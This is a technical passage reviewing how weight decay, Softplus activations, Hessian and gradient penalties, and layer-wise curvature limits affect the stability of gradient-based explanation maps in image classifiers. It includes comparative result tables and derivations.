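| ReLU | 88.63% | 0.45 | undefined at kinks |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 88.76% | 0.53 | 59.6 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 86.80% | 0.63 | 28.5 |
| Softplus, β = 0.5 | 85.36% | 0.67 | 16.8 |

Softplus with β = 10 or 5 kept the full accuracy but raised the correlation by only 0.04 and 0.08, respectively. The gains were larger at β = 1 and below, but accuracy fell by about two to three points. Softplus helped more when the noise was weaker. Without weight decay, replacing ReLU with softplus at β = 5 raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.88 at ν = 0.005, but only from 0.32 to 0.39 at ν = 0.025. As in the network with two units, a long enough step still spans most of the gradient's change in direction.

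A very small β makes Softplus almost linear over the range in which its inputs usually fall. Between −1 and 1, its slope climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 at β = 10, but only from 0.38 to 0.62 at β = 0.5. A network of nearly linear layers is itself nearly linear, so its explanation maps are stable but its predictions are poor.

The other problem is drift, because softplus never outputs zero. Srinivas and colleagues point out that applying it n times to an input of zero gives log(n + 1)/β, which grows with depth and becomes infinite as β approaches zero. The CIFAR-10 network has five activation layers. Ignoring the weights between them, these layers turn 0 into 0.18 at β = 10 and into 3.6 at β = 0.5. Biases can subtract this offset, but the network has to learn them.

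Strong weight decay makes a small β more harmful. Small weights keep the inputs to the activation functions close to zero, where a Softplus with a small β is closest to a straight line. Without decay, lowering β from 10 to 0.5 reduced accuracy by 1.1 points. With decay of λ = 0.005, it reduced accuracy by 8.5 points, from 86.1% to 77.6%.

### A penalty on the Hessian

Weight decay and Softplus lower the curvature indirectly. The remaining proposal adds the curvature to the training loss:

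L = L₀ + ζ Σₓ ‖H(x)‖_F²,

where the sum runs over the training images and ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Dombrowski and colleagues used it only with Softplus, because the penalty for a ReLU network would be zero at almost every image and training would have nothing to reduce.

To keep the penalty affordable, they estimate it from Hv, drawing the entries of v independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The i-th entry of Hv is Σⱼ Hᵢⱼvⱼ, so the squared length of Hv is

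‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ Hᵢⱼ Hᵢₖ vⱼ vₖ.

The average of vⱼvₖ over many draws is 1 when j and k are the same and 0 otherwise. Only the terms with j = k survive the averaging, which leaves

average of ‖Hv‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ² = ‖H‖_F².

Suppose H has 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that ‖H‖_F² = 25. The draw v = (1, −0.5) gives Hv = (3, −2) and an estimate of 13. The draw v = (0.5, 1.5) gives Hv = (1.5, 6) and an estimate of about 38. Single estimates vary widely, but their average approaches 25 as more are taken.

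Each estimate takes two backward passes, regardless of how many pixels the image has. Training then requires differentiating ‖Hv‖² with respect to the weights, which adds another backward pass through the whole calculation.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that one random vector per image was enough to estimate the Hessian norm. The relative error against the true norm was 6% for a single draw, and smaller when they averaged over a batch of images. An error this small suggests that the curvature of their network is spread over a hundred or more directions. If k directions share the curvature equally, the estimate of ‖H‖_F² has a relative standard deviation of √(2/k), which would be 141% if all the curvature were in one direction.

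The next table follows one series of networks, all with λ = 0.0005 and β = 10, as the penalty grows.

| ζ | Accuracy | Correlation at ν = 0.025 | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 88.96% | 0.62 | 35.5 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 88.24% | 0.73 | 17.7 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 87.61% | 0.83 | 7.3 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 86.54% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 84.80% | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻² | 82.72% | 0.90 | 0.4 |

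Of the three changes, the Hessian penalty raises the correlation most for each point of accuracy lost. A penalty of 10⁻⁵ raised the correlation by 0.34 and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, whereas lowering β to 0.5 raised the correlation by 0.18 and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. The penalty also does more than shrink the weights. Across the whole series, the Hessian norm fell by a factor of more than 200, while the average weight norm fell only from 11.2 to 7.7.

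Strengthening the penalty beyond 10⁻³ reduced accuracy without any benefit. The paper describes the correlation as slowly converging to one, but in this series it rose no higher than 0.90, and no network in the appendix exceeded 0.94 at this noise level. The last step in the table more than halved the Hessian norm without making the maps more stable, likely because a network can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its scores. The two max-pooling layers may also contribute, since Softplus does not smooth their kinks.

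The noise test suits this penalty particularly well because faint Gaussian noise is a scaled-down version of v, so training to reduce ‖Hv‖² for random v is close to training for the test. The test is a fair measure of stability under random noise, but it overstates stability against deliberately chosen perturbations.

### Weight decay inside the combination

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that combining the three changes helps most. For their main comparison they chose λ = 0.0005, β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁶, which raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.73. According to the appendix, this network was also more accurate than the original, at 88.24% against 85.75%.

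But the original network had no weight decay, which most practitioners would use. A ReLU network with weight decay (λ = 0.0005) reached 88.63% accuracy and a correlation of 0.45. Compared with that network, Softplus and the penalty still gave a good result, raising the correlation by 0.28, but they lowered accuracy by 0.4 points instead of raising it.

The combined network does not need weight decay to be stable, either. With the same β and ζ but λ = 0, the correlation was also 0.73, and the accuracy was 85.74%. Among the networks with β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻⁵, stronger decay made the maps less stable.

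| λ | Accuracy | Correlation at ν = 0.025 | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.56% | 0.84 | 8.5 |
| 0.00005 | 85.87% | 0.84 | 8.2 |
| 0.0005 | 87.61% | 0.83 | 7.3 |
| 0.005 | 85.59% | 0.72 | 3.7 |
| 0.01 | 79.87% | 0.69 | 2.5 |

Both the Hessian norm and the stability fall from the top of this table to the bottom, whereas the bound suggests that stability should rise as the Hessian norm falls. Scale may explain this. Strong weight decay makes the scores, the gradient and the Hessian all smaller. The penalty depends on the absolute size of the Hessian, so it is then already low and does little to reduce the curvature relative to the gradient. Normalised curvature would presumably have shown this, but the appendix gives only absolute norms.

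Another pair of networks, both with β = 10, shows that the absolute Hessian norm can be misleading. The network with λ = 0.005 and no penalty had a norm of 9.5 and a correlation of 0.64, while the one with no decay and ζ = 10⁻⁵ had a norm of 8.5 and a correlation of 0.84. For this small CNN, it is therefore sensible to combine moderate weight decay for accuracy with a smooth activation function and a Hessian penalty for stability.

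Combining extreme settings gives the worst trade-off between correlation and accuracy. With λ = 0.01, β = 0.5 and ζ = 10⁻², the correlation reached 0.94 and the accuracy was 67.8%. A network with no weight decay, β = 10 and ζ = 10⁻³ had the same correlation and an accuracy of 82.4%.

### Other explanation methods and other noise

Because the changes apply to the network, Dombrowski and colleagues could test them with several kinds of map. Besides the three already described, they used two that pass importance back through the network by special rules. Guided Backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values at every activation function. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts with an importance of 1 at the predicted class. In most layers, it divides each neuron's importance among the neurons below in proportion to their positive contributions. The first layer uses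 a different rule that accounts for the bounds on pixel values.

| Explanation map | Original network | Combined network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.98 |

These are average correlations over the full CIFAR-10 test set at ν = 0.025. The order of the methods stayed the same, and those with the least stable maps gained the most. The spread between images also narrowed, from a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.08 for the Gradient explanation.

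LRP was very stable even on the original network, probably because it gives a neuron importance in proportion to its output. When a neuron crosses its kink and switches on, its contribution to the gradient jumps, but its output is still close to zero, so the LRP map changes gradually. LRP on the original network was more stable than the Gradient explanation on the combined one, so the choice of explanation method made a bigger difference than the training did. Stability alone is no reason to prefer LRP, since a map can also be stable because it depends little on the network.

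They repeated the Gradient tests with two other kinds of noise. Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, gave nearly the same results. Salt-and-pepper noise turns a few random pixels black or white, and at the lowest level it changed only three pixels per image. All three training methods still helped, but the benefit of Softplus and the Hessian penalty was smaller.

The length of the step probably explains this. Turning three mid-grey pixels black or white changes nine channel values by half their range, which is a step of length 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gaussian noise at the same nominal level has a length of about 0.28. Constraining curvature at an image limits how fast the gradient changes near that image, but has less effect farther away.

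### How far the numbers can be trusted

All 145 networks use the same architecture, with about 1.1 million weights, and the same collection of very small images. The best reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where larger CNNs exceed 95%. The study does not show whether the same λ, β and ζ would suit a deeper network or photographs of ordinary size. The right ζ depends on the scale of the scores, so the same value may not suit even another network for the same images.

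The accuracy figures are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Dombrowski and colleagues tried to train the networks to similar accuracy, for at most 200 passes through the data, and did not tune the other training settings. If some networks could have improved with longer training, the figures in the appendix are lower than those networks could reach, and it is uncertain how much each constraint reduces accuracy.

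Some of the variation also looks like chance. With λ = 0.01 and β = 10, accuracy was 80.4% without a penalty and 79.8% with ζ = 10⁻⁶, but only 64.4% with the weaker penalty of 10⁻⁷. There is no plausible reason for a weaker penalty to do so much more damage, so that training run probably went wrong. With λ = 0.0005 and β = 0.5, the network at ζ = 10⁻⁷ was also about seven points less accurate than its neighbours. Differences of half a point between two networks, including the apparent loss of accuracy from the combined recipe, therefore mean little. The steady rise in correlation as ζ increases is much more convincing because it recurs at every combination of λ and β, with only minor exceptions.

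The averages also cover the whole test set, including images the network misclassified and images whose prediction changed when noise was added. Accuracy fell only mildly at these noise levels, so including these images is unlikely to explain the increase from 0.32 to 0.73, though it may account for a small part of it.

### Perturbations designed to disturb the map

The paper tested its methods only on random perturbations, although it presents them as protection against manipulation and calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed". The experiments did not include a search for the change to an image that would most disturb its map, although the 2019 study had shown how effective such a search can be.

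Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) ran that test on all three ideas in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*. They attacked the maps in two ways, adjusting the image step by step while keeping the predicted class. In the ranking attack, they tried to push the most important pixels below the others. In the distance attack, they tried to make the new map as far as possible from the old one. The score was the overlap between the 50 most important features before and after the attack. Their Hessian penalty differs from the random estimate. It compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at one nearby point, in a direction given by the signs of the gradient, and divides the difference by the distance between the two points.

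| Training, on CIFAR-10 | Overlap after the ranking attack | Overlap after the distance attack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no constraint | 66.5% | 68.3% |
| Weight decay | 64.2% | 65.6% |
| Softplus | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| Hessian penalty | 77.1% | 78.7% |

The Hessian penalty helped against both attacks, Softplus helped only a little, and weight decay made the maps slightly easier to disturb. The pattern was much the same on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. There, the penalty raised the overlap after the ranking attack from 59.0% to 85.2%, Softplus raised it to 62.9%, and weight decay left it almost unchanged at 59.1%. These results fit the CIFAR-10 noise tests, in which the penalty gave the largest gains, but they do not support weight decay as a defence against a deliberate attack. They come from different networks, and from a single reported setting for each method, so a different λ or β might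 have done better.

The order changed on tables of personal and financial data. On a set of census records called Adult, Softplus raised the overlap of the top eight features from 87.6% to 97.4%, while the Hessian penalty lowered it slightly, to 87.1%. Chen and colleagues argue that low curvature isn't enough to preserve a ranking, because the gap between two importance scores matters too. If one feature is only slightly more important than another, a tiny change in the gradient can reverse their order. To a first approximation, when the input moves by at most ε, the average gap between features i and j along the way is at least

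(gap at the start) − (ε/2) × ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖,

where Hᵢ and Hⱼ are the corresponding rows of the Hessian. Training can protect the ranking by shrinking the Hessian or by widening the gap.

Their own method both widens the gaps and lowers the curvature. On CIFAR-10, its best version kept 78.0% of the top 50 after the ranking attack, compared with 77.7% for the same version without its Hessian term and 77.1% for the Hessian penalty alone. For these images, widening the gaps was about as effective as lowering the curvature, and doing both added almost nothing.

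## Penalties on the network's behaviour near each training image

Dombrowski and colleagues penalised the Hessian in one random direction at each training image, but a perturbation designed to disturb an explanation map has a specific direction. Other groups have proposed penalties that use a deliberately chosen direction, limit the slope of the training loss, or compare the explanation maps of two nearby images. Several of these penalties come from research on robust predictions, so the good results reported for them are not always about explanations.

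### From a change in the map to the Hessian

A short step δ changes the Gradient explanation by about Hδ, so to first order, penalising the distance between the maps of two nearby images penalises ‖Hδ‖, the curvature in the direction of δ. The penalty targets the Frobenius norm of H if δ is random and the spectral norm if δ is the worst direction. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) derives the worst-case version and bases a training method on it.

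The robustness of a network's predictions depends on its slope as well as its non-linearity. A steep linear classifier has a perfectly stable explanation map, but a small change to the image can change its prediction. A network with very small slopes can make reliable predictions even if the direction of its gradient changes quickly as the image changes. Accuracy on attacked images is therefore only indirect evidence of how stable the maps are.

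### Comparing the gradient at two points

CURE, short for curvature regularization, is a penalty on the change in the loss gradient over one short step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, had found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. They designed CURE to find out whether low curvature alone would make predictions robust. The training loss becomes

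L = ℓ(x) + γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², with z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖.

Each update computes the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the image, then takes the signs of its entries and rescales them to give a vector z of length 1. It computes a second gradient at the point a distance h from the image in the direction z. The penalty is the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, which is about h²‖Hz‖² when h is small, where H is the Hessian of ℓ with respect to the image. Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, and training then differentiates it with respect to the weights.

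The choice of direction matters because only a few of the loss Hessian's 3,072 eigenvalues were large on CIFAR-10, so a random direction mostly misses the directions of high curvature. The gradient lies much closer to the direction of greatest curvature, with an average cosine of 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied CURE to trained networks for 20 more passes through the data. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0% to 36.3%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. Adversarial training gave 43.7% on attacked images and 79.4% on clean ones. For a larger network, WideResNet, CURE raised accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 41.4% and lowered it on clean ones from 94.6% to 83.1%. Small gradients can make a gradient-based attack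 fail even when the network is easy to fool, so they also tried an attack that uses no gradients. The WideResNet was 44.5% accurate under this attack, so the gradient-based attack had not overlooked an easy way to fool it.

The CURE paper reports no measurements of explanation maps. The best evidence that CURE would stabilise them comes from a 2022 study by Chen, Guo and colleagues, in which a Hessian penalty with almost the same formula made image maps harder to disturb.

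### Why a smaller slope also lowers curvature

CURE measures the curvature of the loss, which has two parts. Let gⱼ be the gradient of class j's score, Hⱼ the Hessian of that score, pⱼ the class's probability and ḡ the average of the gradients weighted by the probabilities. Let yⱼ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating the loss once gives

∇ℓ = Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) gⱼ = ḡ − g(correct).

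Both the probabilities and the class gradients change with the image, so differentiating again gives two sums:

Hessian of ℓ = Σⱼ pⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ)(gⱼ − ḡ)ᵀ + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) Hⱼ.

The first sum is the softmax term from the section on measurement. It is quadratic in the slopes of the class scores and contains none of their second derivatives. Halving the length of every gⱼ with the probabilities unchanged would therefore reduce this part of the curvature to a quarter.

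A penalty on the slope of the loss therefore also acts on the softmax term. If the label were j, the gradient of the loss would be ḡ − gⱼ. The eigenvalues of the softmax term sum to Σⱼ pⱼ‖gⱼ − ḡ‖², which is the average squared slope of the loss over labels drawn with the network's own probabilities. The second sum has no such exact link to slope, but in a deep network the same weights affect both the slopes and the second derivatives, so shrinking one tends to shrink the other.

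The formula also explains why CURE's direction works. With ten classes, the softmax term has at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, because the probability-weighted sum of the ten vectors gⱼ − ḡ is zero. With two classes it has only one, and the corresponding eigenvector is parallel to the loss gradient.

### Penalising the slope itself

The gradient-norm penalty uses one gradient per image:

L = ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖².

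Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, squares its length and differentiates the result with respect to the weights. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, trace the idea to Drucker and LeCun in 1992 and its use against attacks to Ross and Doshi-Velez in 2018. A step of length ε can raise a linear loss by at most ε‖∇ℓ‖, so a smaller gradient limits how much an attack of that size can raise the loss.

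Wang and colleagues use the triangle inequality to show that two gradient maps near the same image can't differ by more than twice the length of the longest gradient in that neighbourhood. This limits the absolute change in the map, but not how much the normalised map can change.

The penalty can still reduce curvature as well as shrink the gradient. In the CIFAR-100 networks of Srinivas and colleagues, it cut the normalised curvature of the loss by about two thirds, though smaller class scores may account for some of that reduction.

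### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), the method of Wang and colleagues, penalises curvature in the worst direction. A ReLU network's class scores have no second derivative to penalise, so SSR uses the softmax term alone:

L = ℓ(x) + βsξ,

where ξ is the largest eigenvalue of Σⱼ pⱼ (gⱼ − ḡ)(gⱼ − ḡ)ᵀ, β sets the strength of the penalty and s brings it to the scale of the loss.

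For CIFAR-10 this matrix has 3,072 rows, but SSR doesn't need to build it. The matrix equals BBᵀ, where B can have one column √pⱼ(gⱼ − ḡ) for each class. BᵀB has the same non-zero eigenvalues and only ten rows. Each update computes the ten class gradients, forms this smaller matrix, finds its largest eigenvalue and differentiates that eigenvalue with respect to the weights. SSR needs one gradient per class, so it would take far more computation for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

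Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and attacked the maps of 500 images, allowing each pixel value to change by 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. They plot each score against attack strength on a logarithmic scale and report the area under the curve. The averages below are these areas divided by 3, the width of that scale, for Gradient×Input under an attack on the 20 most important pixels.

| Training | Training accuracy | Hours per pass through the data | Importance still on the original top 20 | Spearman correlation | Cosine distance (0 is best) |
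|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not reported | not reported | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| SSR, β = 0.3 | 81.2% | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial | 82.9% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| IG-NORM | 49.5% | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

SSR improved all three scores, though the gain on the top 20 pixels was small. IG-NORM, a penalty on the map itself, produced by far the most stable maps, but the network trained with it misclassified half the training images. Wang and colleagues found IG-NORM sensitive to the initial weights and reported the best of several attempts.

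It is uncertain how much SSR reduces accuracy. All the reported accuracies are for training images, and none is for ordinary training. A ResNet-20 normally exceeds 90% on CIFAR-10 test images, so 81.2% on training images suggests a considerable loss.

The adversarial baseline was also very weak. Its training perturbations had a length of 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.001 on a scale of 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues mention that adversarial training gave much more stable maps when they rescaled the pixels to between 0 and 1. The table therefore supports SSR over ordinary training, but not over adversarial training in general.

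### Penalising the change in the map

Chen, Wu and colleagues built their penalty on Integrated Gradients. Instead of a black baseline, they start from the training image x and follow the gradient of the loss to a perturbed image x′. Their first objective, IG-NORM, is

L = ℓ(x) + λ max ‖IG(x, x′)‖₁,

where the maximum is over all x′ within a small distance of x and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values. An update has two stages. An attack first searches for the x′ that makes the penalty largest. Training then holds x′ fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the total.

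The second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, also evaluates the loss at the perturbed image:

L = max {ℓ(x′) + β‖IG(x, x′)‖₁}.

This method is adversarial training with an added penalty on the map. The importance values in IG(x, x′) add up to ℓ(x′) − ℓ(x), so penalising their plain sum would amount to adversarial training alone. Taking absolute values prevents large positive and negative values from cancelling in the sum.

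To first order, IG-NORM penalises slope, unlike a penalty on the change in the Gradient explanation. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average derivative by the change in that pixel, so for a small step

IG(x, x′)ᵢ ≈ δᵢ × (∂ℓ/∂xᵢ + ½(Hδ)ᵢ).

If every pixel can change by at most ε, the leading part of the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. Curvature affects only the smaller second term. Chen, Wu and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, a penalty of this kind with strength 1 reduces to adversarial training. It therefore penalises the weights, even though the Gradient explanation of a linear class score never changes.

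IG(x, x′) is also not exactly the change in a map with a black baseline. For example, suppose f = x1 × x2 and the input moves from (1, 1) to (1, 2). With (0, 0) as the baseline, the map goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), a change of (0.5, 0.5). Integrating straight from the first point to the second gives (0, 1), which has the same total but different values for each pixel. *FAR* (2020) avoids this problem by using the unperturbed image as the baseline for both maps when it derives IG-NORM from a general penalty on map changes.

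Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, add two terms to adversarial training. The first, a contrastive term, concentrates the correct class's map on a few pixels and spreads the runner-up class's map evenly. Let T and N be those two maps, rescaled to positive values that sum to 1, and U the uniform map. The term is

KL(U‖N) − KL(U‖T),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The second term compares each pixel's original importance Aᵢ with its change ΔAᵢ. It adds |ΔAᵢ| where the two have opposite signs and |Aᵢ × ΔAᵢ| where they have the same sign, so an increase in a pixel's existing importance costs more for pixels that already matter.

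The next table shows accuracy on clean test images, followed by top-k overlap after an attack on the Integrated Gradients map. GTSRB contains traffic signs, and Flower contains photographs of 17 kinds of flower. The value of k is 1,000 for Flower and 100 for the other datasets.

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% / 46.6% | 90.9% / 39.0% | 98.6% / 54.2% | 86.8% / 8.1% |
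| Adversarial | 98.4% / 62.6% | 85.7% / 46.1% | 97.6% / 68.9% | 83.8% / 55.9% |
| IG-NORM | 98.7% / 71.4% | 85.1% / 59.2% | 97.0% / 74.8% | 85.3% / 64.7% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 98.3% / 72.5% | 85.4% / 72.1% | 95.7% / 74.0% | 82.4% / 66.3% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 98.4% / 81.0% | 85.5% / 81.5% | 97.6% / 77.2% | 83.1% / 69.5% |

The ordinary Flower network's overlap was 8.1%, barely above the 6.1% expected by chance for images of 128 by 128 pixels. Adversarial training alone produced most of the improvement on Flower. The penalty on the map contributed more on Fashion-MNIST. Chen, Wu and colleagues call the loss of accuracy very small, which is fair for MNIST but not for Fashion-MNIST, where it was more than five points.

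Their claim of consistently better maps than adversarial training holds for IG-SUM-NORM but not quite for IG-NORM. IG-NORM scored slightly below adversarial training on Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the order of every pair of pixels, for Fashion-MNIST (0.617 against 0.625) and Flower (0.759 against 0.778).

Sarkar and colleagues also trained networks with only one of their two terms. On Fashion-MNIST, the contrastive term alone gave an overlap of 78.8%, more than IG-SUM-NORM, although it doesn't penalise changes in the map. Widening the gaps between important and unimportant pixels probably explains this, as it did in the experiments of Chen, Guo and colleagues. But a concentrated map doesn't necessarily describe the network better, since a network may use evidence from all over the image.

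A penalty on distance has another weakness, which is that shrinking every gradient lowers it without changing the normalised map. A penalty on the angle avoids this. For a short step, the gradient turns by about

‖part of Hδ perpendicular to ∇g‖ / ‖∇g‖,

which does not depend on the scale of g. In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2023), Joo and colleagues combined a penalty based on the cosine between neighbouring gradients with one on their distance. The AdvAAT method, a baseline in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022), likewise compares the Integrated Gradients maps of the original and perturbed images directly, instead of penalising the size of IG(x, x′).

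### Cost and choice of settings

All the penalties use gradients with respect to the image, and training has to differentiate those gradients again to update the weights. The amount of computation depends largely on the number of gradients.

| Penalty | Designed for | Work per image and update, before the weights change |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | Accuracy on new images, later robust predictions | 1 gradient |
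| CURE | Robust predictions | 2 gradients |
| SSR | Stable maps | 1 gradient per class |
| IG-NORM | Stable maps | 7 search steps, each with 5 gradients (settings of Wang and colleagues) |

Sarkar and colleagues' terms add at most 20 to 25% to the training time of Chen, Wu and colleagues' method.

Searching for the worst direction takes more computation than guessing it. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, start from a random vector v and take ten steps that increase ‖Hv‖, rescaling v each time. They do this separately for the score difference between the correct class and every other class, so a ten-class problem needs 90 steps per image. Their loss penalises both the gradient and the Hessian. On Fashion-MNIST, predictions withstood attacks better than with a gradient penalty alone, but on MNIST this was true only for large perturbations.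 They did not test maps either, and they describe the evaluation as preliminary.

The strength of a penalty sets the balance between stability and accuracy. When Wang and colleagues raised β from 0.3 to 0.9 in SSR, training accuracy after 25 passes fell from 81% to 62%, and some stability scores did not improve. The strength needed also depends on the pixel scale. Changing the range from 0–1 to 0–255 divides every second derivative by 255², or about 65,000, so SSR needed s = 1,000,000 for the larger range and only s = 1 for the smaller.

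The step size h in CURE determines how far from each training image the penalty reaches. With a tiny step, the penalty measures the Hessian at one point, while a long step also penalises gradient changes that the network may need to tell classes apart. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues increased h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five passes, then kept it constant. If pixel values range from 0 to 255, as they report, an h of 1.5 moves each value in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 0.03 levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same h would move each value by the equivalent of about 7 levels, close to the 8 allowed in their attacks. Anyone reusing this h would therefore need to check the pixel scale first.

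### How a penalty can fall without steadying the map

A network can reduce a penalty on its loss by becoming more confident on the training images. The table below gives an example for a two-class ReLU network whose score difference has a gradient of length 2. The left-hand column shows the values calculated from the loss formulas for an image with a correct-class probability of 0.9, and the right-hand column shows the values after doubling both class scores.

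| Measurement at the training image | Original scores | Doubled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Slope of the loss | 0.20 | 0.049 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Normalised curvature of the loss | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Doubling the scores cuts the slope to a quarter of its value and the eigenvalue almost in half, so it would lower both the gradient-norm penalty and the SSR penalty. Yet the normalised maps of the class scores stay the same. At an image where the network is undecided between the two classes, doubling the scores raises the slope from 1 to 2 and the eigenvalue from 1 to 4. The network is more likely to be undecided on test images than on training images.

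This is one way to overfit a penalty, and it is consistent with the much larger gradient and Hessian norms that Srinivas and colleagues measured on test images. The value of a penalty at the end of training is therefore poor evidence of stability. Measuring the maps on held-out images gives direct evidence, as does the normalised curvature of the class scores if the activation function is smooth.

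Optimisation can also fail. When Chen, Wu and colleagues stopped training IG-NORM on MNIST, the ordinary loss was about 1 and the map term was still between 10 and 20. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the correct class, which is low for a network that classifies almost 99% of the digits correctly. The penalty had apparently shrunk the class scores considerably. They also found that training was unstable for deeper networks, which they attribute to the second derivatives.

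Mustafa and colleagues penalise the Hessian of differences between class scores. In a ReLU network this Hessian is zero at almost every image, so they need a smooth activation function. SSR avoids this problem by using the Hessian of the loss instead. In a ReLU network, however, that Hessian depends only on the predicted probabilities and the slopes of the class scores, so it does not measure the kinks where the class-score gradient changes.

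CURE compares gradients at two points, so it can detect a kink that lies between them. For example, it would detect the jump in the two-unit ReLU network, even though the Hessian is zero at both points. Training can reduce the difference by shrinking the weights of the neurons that switch on or off between the points. But the penalty doesn't push the kinks farther from the image, because moving a kink slightly leaves both gradients unchanged. With Softplus the gradient changes gradually, so the same penalty can also move the bends away from the training images.

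## Limiting curvature layer by layer

A penalty at the training images requires computing extra gradients at every update and acts directly only near those images. At the NeurIPS 2022 machine-learning conference, Srinivas and colleagues instead proposed limiting how sharply each layer can bend and how steep it can be. These limits are properties of the layers, so they apply at every image, including images outside the training set. The researchers call a network trained this way a low-curvature neural network (LCNN).

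On CIFAR-100, the LCNN had about a quarter of an ordinary network's normalised curvature and almost the same accuracy. A network with plain Softplus did equally well and took less time to train.

### Curvature in a chain of one-dimensional functions

The method starts from a lemma about functions of a single number. Suppose L such functions form a chain, f(x) = f_L(…f₂(f₁(x))…). By the chain rule, the slope of the whole chain is the product of the layers' slopes, each taken at the value that reaches that layer. If none of the slopes is zero, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

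log|f′| = log|f₁′| + log|f₂′| + ⋯ + log|f_L′|.

Now differentiate both sides with respect to x. The left side becomes f″/f′. On the right, the term for layer i becomes fᵢ″/fᵢ′ multiplied by the rate at which that layer's input changes with x, which is the product of all the earlier slopes. This gives

f″/f′ = Σᵢ (fᵢ″/fᵢ′) × (f₁′ × ⋯ × fᵢ₋₁′).

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so

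|f″/f′| ≤ Σᵢ |fᵢ″/fᵢ′| × |f₁′ × ⋯ × fᵢ₋₁′|.

The left side is the normalised curvature of the chain. Each layer adds its own normalised curvature, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. Steep early layers amplify the curvature of a later layer because the same change in x moves that layer's input farther. The slopes of the layers after it cancel because they multiply f″ and f′ equally. The bound of Dombrowski and colleagues does not divide by the gradient, so it still contains the weights of every layer.

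For example, a chain might double its input, apply Softplus with β = 1, triple the result and apply the same Softplus again. The normalised curvature of Softplus is β × (1 − slope). At x = 0, the first Softplus has a slope of 1/2 and a normalised curvature of 1/2, which the earlier doubling multiplies by 2, so it contributes 1. The second Softplus receives an input of 2.08, where its slope is 8/9 and its normalised curvature is 1/9. The earlier slopes multiply to 2 × 1/2 × 3 = 3, so it contributes 1/3, and the total is 4/3. A bound that holds at every x has to use the largest possible value of each factor, which gives 2 + 6 = 8.

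The lemma printed by Srinivas and colleagues wrongly includes fᵢ′ in the product. This version fails even for a single Softplus. The normalised curvature at zero is β/2, but the printed formula gives β/4. One line of the proof in their appendix has the correct range. The error doesn't matter once every factor is replaced by its maximum, because the maximum slope of Softplus is 1.

### The theorem for whole networks

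Real layers have many neurons. Let nᵢ be the number of neurons in layer i, Cᵢ its largest normalised curvature, and Sⱼ the largest factor by which layer j can stretch a small change to its input. The theorem of Srinivas and colleagues is then

normalised curvature of the network ≤ Σᵢ nᵢ × Cᵢ × (S₁ × ⋯ × Sᵢ).

Only the activation layers add terms, because convolutions and other linear layers have no curvature. The right side doesn't depend on the image, so training could reduce it without calculating a Hessian.

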